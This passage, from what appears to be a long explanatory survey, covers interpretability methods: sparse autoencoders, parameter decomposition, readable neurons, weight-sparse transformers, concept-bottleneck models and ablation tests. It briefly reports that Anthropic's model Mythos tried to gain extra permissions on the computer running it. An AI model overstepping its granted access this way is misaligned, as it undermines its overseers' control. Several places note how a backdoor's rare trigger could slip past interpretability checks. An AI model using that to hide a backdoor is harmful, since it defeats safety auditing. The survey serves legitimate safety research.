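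ARC plans to explain a trained network by starting with an explanation of the randomly initialized network and updating it at each step of training. There is a theoretical reason to follow training instead of studying only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, the weights would still determine everything the network does, but reading them would be no more informative than testing the network.

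ARC has only tentative ideas about how to describe the structure that training creates and use that description in an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that good toy examples should be a great help, and that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".

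## Splitting a trained network into readable parts

ARC's work on the 432-parameter network stalled partly because nobody could separate the roles of most of its neurons. A language model has the same problem with billions of parameters, and explaining one requires first deciding what counts as a part. Researchers have tried the network's own neurons, features that a second network extracts from the activations, and pieces of the parameters. They started with neurons, largely switched to extracted features from 2023, and in 2026 began to argue over whether the switch had been necessary.

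A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate in reading from the residual stream and adding to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers process each token separately. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP layer. Each such neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

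### Superposition

Researchers moved away from analysing networks neuron by neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, appeared to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. On this view, a feature is a direction, or a pattern of activations across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

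Two activations can store three features this way. Suppose the features are French text, computer code and recipes, and their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A French novel produces the activations (1, 0), so French reads as 1, while code and recipes each total −0.5 and correctly read as zero. A program with French comments produces the sum of the French and code directions, (0.5, 0.87), so French and code each read as about 0.5 instead of 1.

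The scheme therefore works if features seldom occur together and the network can tolerate some interference when they do. Thousands of activations leave room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This could make a backdoor harder to find, because its trigger is rare by definition.

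Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out the idea of superposition on toy networks in 2022. It is less certain that superposition occurs in large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats this as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons could have other causes, and the methods designed to undo superposition can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

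### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main method for splitting a network into readable parts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers run the model on a lot of text and record its activations at one point, such as the residual stream halfway through. Each record is a list x of perhaps several thousand numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. To get each entry, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero.

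The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x from f. Every feature has a direction d, and the rebuilt list is

x̂ = b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

where b is a list of constants. Nobody specifies what the features should be. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the following quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average:

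Loss = ‖x − x̂‖<sup>2</sup> + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>)

The squared difference between x and x̂ measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The sum multiplied by λ is a penalty for using features, and a higher λ penalizes them more. All the directions have length 1, because otherwise longer directions and smaller entries in f would lower the penalty without making the explanation any sparser.

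In the French example, let x be (2, 0), let b be zero and let λ be 0.1. With the three directions above, 2 units of French rebuild x exactly, with a penalty of 0.2. Because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts, 3 units of French, 1 of code and 1 of recipes also rebuild x exactly, but with a penalty of 0.5. Training minimises the sum of the error and the penalty, so it favours the first solution, which is the readable one. The penalty also biases the amount of French slightly downward. For example, 1.95 units give an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, and their total of 0.1975 is lower than the exact solution's 0.2. Many later autoencoders avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest few entries in f.

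To find out what a feature stands for, researchers or another AI model read the passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. A related tool, the transcoder, uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. This lets researchers follow a computation from one feature to the next.

### What the dictionaries missed

Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for bugs in code and for deception. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in their checks, leaving around 12 million in use.

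Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably fallen orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, for example, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. Amodei later suggested that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

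When researchers replace a model's real activations with the rebuilt ones, the reconstruction error makes its predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers made the damage look small because they reported the rise in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on a linear scale. Loss falls quickly early in training, but each small improvement later takes far more computing power, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

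Two studies also found that dictionaries did no better in practice than a simpler method. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use dictionary features to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They compared these features with a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request missing from those examples, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December by Neel Nanda, Smith and other members of the team, describes a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a similar finding by Kantamneni and colleagues. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, they found that autoencoders did not beat logistic regression,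 a standard way to fit a linear probe.

These results leave dictionaries some use in exploring a model, because a dictionary might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for, while a probe finds only what its makers already have examples of. The results count more heavily against the hope of listing every feature and checking that none is unsafe. If a dictionary captured everything in the activations, a detector built from it should have done about as well as the probe.

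The features also turned out to be less precise than they had looked. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. Teams that made dictionaries for the same model got different results. Even an accurate label can mislead people about what a feature does. Anthropic investigated why its model Mythos had tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on, and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risky actions and hold back.

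*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists five conditions that a good dictionary must meet together. Its features must not duplicate one another, must cover every concept, and must all be in use. Each feature must have one meaning, and most must be inactive on any given input. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary failed two of these conditions, because it had no features for many London boroughs and most of its features were unused.

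### Splitting the parameters

A dictionary of features describes the information in a network, but not which weights produce it. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into pieces. Suppose a layer computes two outputs, 2a + b and 2a − b, from the inputs a and b. Its four weights can be split into two pieces. One adds 2a to both outputs, and the other adds b to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When b is zero, deleting the second piece doesn't change the outputs. Each piece responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern, so it is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of weight matrix.

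A real weight matrix can be split into such pieces in endless ways, so researchers need rules for choosing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four. The pieces must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should matter on any one input, and each should be simple. The fourth and strictest rule is that wholly or partly deleting any combination of the pieces that do not matter on a given input must leave the output unchanged.

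The strict rule prevents the common mistake of treating pieces that cancel each other out as unnecessary. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, so a weaker test would call both unnecessary. Under the strict rule, both matter because deleting only one changes the output.

The method trains another network to estimate how much each piece matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece that scores 1 must stay at full strength, while one that scores 0 can be set to any strength from zero to full. There are too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so the method tries some at random and also searches for the one that damages the network's output most. It then adjusts the pieces so that even this damage is small. It also penalizes every piece that matters, with an extra penalty for those that matter often, to keep unrelated jobs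 from ending up in one piece.

Earlier versions of the method worked only on small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) demonstrated one version on models slightly larger than earlier toy examples. The 2026 version handled a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which appears to be the largest anyone has decomposed as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. About 10,000 of the resulting pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

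With every piece switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. The original model was that good after 82 per cent of its training compute. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the pieces that should not have mattered, the loss rose to 2.84, equivalent to 27 per cent of the compute. When they kept only the pieces that scored above a half, it rose to 3.02, or 8 per cent. For comparison, they cite a figure of 10 per cent for an autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. They replaced a whole model rather than a single layer, but their model was much smaller, and the two models may not have used their training equally efficiently.

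The harmful combinations are a greater worry. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the altered model still wrote text that made some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions diverged about 30 times as much from the original's, and nothing useful remained. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every attack of this kind. But someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour cannot yet treat the "unimportant" pieces as harmless.

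One advantage of the decomposition over neurons and most dictionaries is that it works on attention layers as well as MLP layers. Attention layers contain several units called heads, and the researchers found readable computations that ran across more than one head. They also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicted emotions. Their method lost less accuracy than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, but this lead disappeared when they trained both methods towards the same objectives.

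In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied parameter decomposition to much larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They analysed one weight matrix in each of three models. Their method ties each piece of the matrix to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to pass through the layers above.

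Cao and colleagues measured readability by showing an AI judge five passages, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asking it to pick the odd one out. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62 per cent of the time for the new method's pieces and 20 per cent for those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing. The new method also works at a larger scale. But Cao and colleagues left out the rule about deleting any combination of pieces, which had made parameter decomposition strict, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

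### The return to neurons

A few researchers kept studying neurons directly while others built replacements for them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for this approach. They examined 13 published transcoders and found many features that closely matched a single neuron, both in what activated them and in what they added to the model. In the models' later layers, these features accounted for over half of all feature activity. They also reappeared reliably in transcoders trained from different random starting points. Much of the rest changed from run to run, which may explain why different teams' dictionaries disagreed.

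Neurons were worse than transcoder features at capturing fine detail. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching feature responded to the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when they activated strongly, but harder over their full range of activation.

Cammarata, who worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and the rest of the field misread the examples that had convinced them of superposition. He now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape they share. He also withdraws the example in which a car feature was spread over several dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network stored the car feature this way so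 that later neurons could recover it, but he found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

InceptionV1 still had a last layer in which almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata puts this down to faults in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with design improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, but these did not combine unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds.

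This is good evidence that a small network does not have to mix its concepts together, and some encouragement for training networks to be readable from the start. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, whose deep layers still come out messy when Cammarata retrains it. For those layers, he relies on following the least readable neurons through training. He says that they gradually extend to related inputs, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

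Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. Neurons in most current models can take large positive or large negative values, so he counts each sign separately as a "pole". In Qwen3-32B he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, but the new figure also depends on which activations the analyst ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both points and warns against relying on any single score.

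The following month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks to zero for each piece of text, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity by function into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

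They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that read only the description could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. By following a description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The last test is demanding because a description that only summarised the passages that most activated the neuron would give little help in writing text that activated it even more.

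Work at Anthropic suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates on two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

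The practical results were more modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionary features had also done worse than such classifiers. But using neurons requires no extra training, and they worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

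### What a readable neuron leaves unexplained

Cammarata's essay spread widely and drew sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America article, summarises three researchers' objections, first reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

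All three responded to the essay before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Those measurements address part of Potts's complaint, since Goodfire has now passed tests it could have failed. They do less to counter Nanda's view, because dictionary features also looked readable one at a time in 2023, and problems appeared when researchers tried to explain a whole model with them or put them to use.

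One possible source of further trouble is the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed, which may carry a good deal of what the model learned late in training. Removing them raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, but in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model a rise of about 5 per cent, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training. The two models are very different, so the figures do not convert directly.

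The 95 per cent accuracy needs similar care. Suppose that a neuron activates strongly on one passage in a thousand, and that its description is 95 per cent accurate both for passages that activate the neuron and for those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the description would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also wrongly identify 4,995 others. It would therefore predict the neuron's activations poorly, even though it fairly summarised what the neuron is for.

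Rare cases are even harder. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. That mode is harmless, but a backdoor could also be a rare mode of a neuron with an ordinary main function. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to anticipate problems that appear when models encounter unfamiliar situations. Tests on ordinary text reveal little about those problems, even when the descriptions do well on average.

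The number of neurons is also an obstacle. A follow-up study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that are not mixture-of-experts, though in one of them by only 40 per cent.

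The figure of 7.8 per cent for the active neurons kept in Goodfire's test of its own model left out a "shared expert", a block of neurons that every token passes through, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. With that block counted, inneratom-ai calculated that the model had kept about 18 per cent, and that 12 per cent would be enough if all the neurons were selected on equal terms. These shares are still small, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggested. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, though, an investigator would have to work out how tens or hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce a single token, and would still have to explain the attention layers.

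Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent is best read as a judgement about those combinations. His team at ARC had got stuck at the same step with its 432-parameter network, where it could interpret a few neurons but could not get from them to an explanation of the whole network's behaviour.

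## Training a network that is readable from the start

Each neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of connections, which is largely why nobody can say how the neurons combine. Researchers can train a new network with few connections, or one whose outputs depend on named concepts, instead of taking an ordinary one apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the most thorough attempt at few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero.

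### Forcing weights to zero

A weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection. After each adjustment of the weights during training, Gao and colleagues kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100 per cent and usually fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, they kept about one weight in 1,000.

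A neuron with so few connections can read only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over hundreds of channels. A sparse autoencoder does not have this effect, because any of its features may still interact with many others. Setting weights to zero guarantees few interactions, as Gao points out in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

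Sparsity makes a model of a given size worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues partly offset this by making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, which also made it easier to interpret.

### Pruning a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input. An algorithm then learned which switches to leave on, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability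 of about 86 per cent.

The resulting circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one with ordinary nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off the circuit for a task and left everything else on, performance on that task collapsed.

One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

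1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is a "quote detector", which is positive for both single and double marks. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The head multiplies a number from the last token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key, to decide how much each earlier token counts. It then adds up a third number, the value, in those proportions. Here the query is always about the same, the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the classifier.

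Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of query times key, which is about 148 for the mark and 1 for each of the others. The mark gets 148/158, or 94 per cent, of the total weight. If the classifier gives +2 for a double mark, the head outputs about 1.9, which makes a double closing mark more likely. For a single mark it outputs about −1.9, which has the opposite effect.

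The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data. Explaining how the model closes strings therefore does not explain what else the same parts do.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of a bracket-counting circuit by predicting a mistake the model would make. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket over 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a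 flat one, and it did, even before pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues found this failure by understanding the algorithm instead of trying inputs until something broke, which is what people hope reading a network will make possible. But they knew which task they were explaining, and they spent about a day on each of three circuits that they had picked because the circuits looked simple. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, which someone looking for a hidden behaviour doesn't have.

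### Comparison with the 2022 circuit

The usual point of comparison is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. The explanation involved 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of the classes, "name-mover" heads that produce the right name and "S-inhibition" heads that suppress the wrong one. Wang and colleagues believed this was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model end to end, though their tests pointed to gaps in the explanation.

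Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, notes that each of those heads has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,600, and that Wang and colleagues' explanation did not cover the MLP layers. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is uneven, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be readable.

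In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) tested small sparse models on a simplified version of the 2022 task, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The circuits were again smaller than those in a dense model and looked readable, but they did not always match what the full model was doing.

In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow sentences about men and "when" had to follow sentences about women. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The algorithm can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model does not perform.

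Another test used only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model must have been matching the first name, because it was also right on 81 per cent of sentences with two men or two women. Yet many pruning runs produced circuits that used only the second rule, which is always wrong on such sentences. Anyone who trusted those circuits would have made false predictions about how the model handles new inputs.

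Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, and acknowledged that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful but much larger circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had also said that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### Reading single weights

Pruning starts from a task, so it leaves out any part of the network that no chosen task uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights in the MLP layers instead. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. In a model trained on simple stories, one weight mattered near words such as "called"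 and "shouted".

They then tested the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25 per cent. The rule could apply to no more than half of all positions, which excluded rules too broad to be informative.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
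| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had reliable rules for when they matter. But around 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the better model had no such rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does in those cases. Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

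### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, for instance by keeping more neurons active, since many stop doing anything during training.

The hardware problem is harder to solve. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the rest of its circuitry. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, so Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

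They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists the size limit and the need for extra computing power as unsolved problems.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models are unlikely to replace frontier models, so Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. A calculation can then begin in one model and finish in the other. Training pushes the results of these mixed calculations to match the dense model's predictions.

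In their main test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

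These experiments involved two behaviours in models with four layers. They show that researchers can use the sparse model to find something that matters in the dense one, but not that the two models carry out the same steps. Covering everything a frontier model does would be too expensive, so the researchers suggest bridging only a narrow, important area, such as deception. That could help explain a behaviour people already suspect, but it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the chosen area.

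### Models built around named concepts

Another design needs much less computing power because it makes only the last stage of the network readable and leaves the rest unchanged. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, used it for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They had AI models tag millions of passages by topic, then merged the tags into about 33,700 named concepts. A smaller model labelled the whole training text with these concepts, and Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels as well as the words.

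The concepts sit between the main body of the transformer and its output. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of every concept's contribution and a remainder that belongs to no concept. In an invented example, the score for "goal" is 3.9, with 3.0 from football, 0.5 from news reporting and 0.4 from the remainder. Removing the football concept at this stage would lower the score by exactly 3.0, so people can correct an output by strengthening or weakening a concept.

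Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap reflects that extra compute as well as any performance lost by making the model readable. In experiments across a thousandfold range of compute, Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The concept stage takes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a version of the design with only 6 million parameters and 623 concepts, in which the concept stage takes up about 30 per cent of the parameters.

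The penalty is small because the design explains much less. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim "total mechanistic transparency". A user can see that the football concept raised the score for "goal", but the transformer that activated the concept is as opaque as any other. The labels can also be incomplete. They give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. A hidden behaviour could work through a concept with a harmless-sounding label, or through the remainder.

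### Whether readable models can reach the frontier

In December 2025, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledged some progress on models that are readable by design, but saw "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues published results for Steerling-8B that weaken this judgement for models that explain their outputs through concepts, although they compared Steerling-8B with small open models rather than frontier ones. The judgement still stands for models that are readable throughout.

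In a defence of sparse models published the same month, Gao argues that they would be useful even if they remained inefficient. He accepts that they cannot scale to the frontier themselves, and elsewhere calls having to train new models a "downside" that he tolerates to get clean circuits. He argues that a fully readable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers how to make a readable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur across models and use them to design more efficient methods. He also thinks that bridges could explain a small slice of an existing model.

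This plan relies on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. So far the evidence that they do is mostly about behaviour. Both kinds of model predict the same tokens poorly, and both make mistakes on the long nested list. But networks can behave alike yet compute differently, as the networks that learned modular addition did.

Retraining may also be less attractive to researchers who are content to work with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of existing models are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them directly. This does not make the individual weights readable, however. Almost none were readable in the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested.

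For now, sparse models are most useful for developing and checking methods. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses them in its experiments because their small circuits are easier to extract and compare. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to frontier models, but only once someone finds a way to split dense weights into readable pieces.

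## Checking an explanation and measuring what it misses

A readable circuit is only a hypothesis about how a network works, and some of the readable circuits that Drori extracted from sparse models were wrong. Researchers test a hypothesis by changing activations while the network runs. If they understand the computation, they should be able to predict which changes will alter the output.

### Removing a part

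The simplest check is ablation, in which researchers remove part of the network, or replace its activation, and see what changes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the non-profit AI safety lab Redwood Research, compares three ways of doing this. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over the data. Resampling ablation sets it to the value it had on another input, chosen at random.

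The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 9 or 11, depending on the input, and later layers rely on it being large. Setting it to 0 may severely degrade the output even if the difference between 9 and 11 has nothing to do with the task. Setting it to 10 does less damage, but later layers still receive a value that never normally occurs. With resampling, they receive 9 or 11 as usual, but the value no longer depends on the current input. If the network still performs well, researchers can conclude that it did not need the information this neuron carried about the inputs they tried. If performance falls, they know the information matters but not what it is.

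To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits, including a test of whether each contained anything unnecessary. In two of them, removing 20 per cent of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit imitated the model. Miller and colleagues, cited in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), found that scores for how well a circuit imitates the model change a great deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

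### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can learn what information a part carries by replacing its activation with one from a specific other input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that the state was Texas.

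The researchers found features for Texas that were active during the calculation. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence, ran it again, and found features for California. When they reran the Dallas sentence with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento".

An ablation could have shown that the Texas features mattered. The swap also shows that they carry the identity of the state and that later layers use it to find the capital. It does not rule out other routes to the answer, and the researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin. A swap also tests only the idea the researchers had in mind. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong ideas may miss the actual structure.

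### Causal scrubbing step by step

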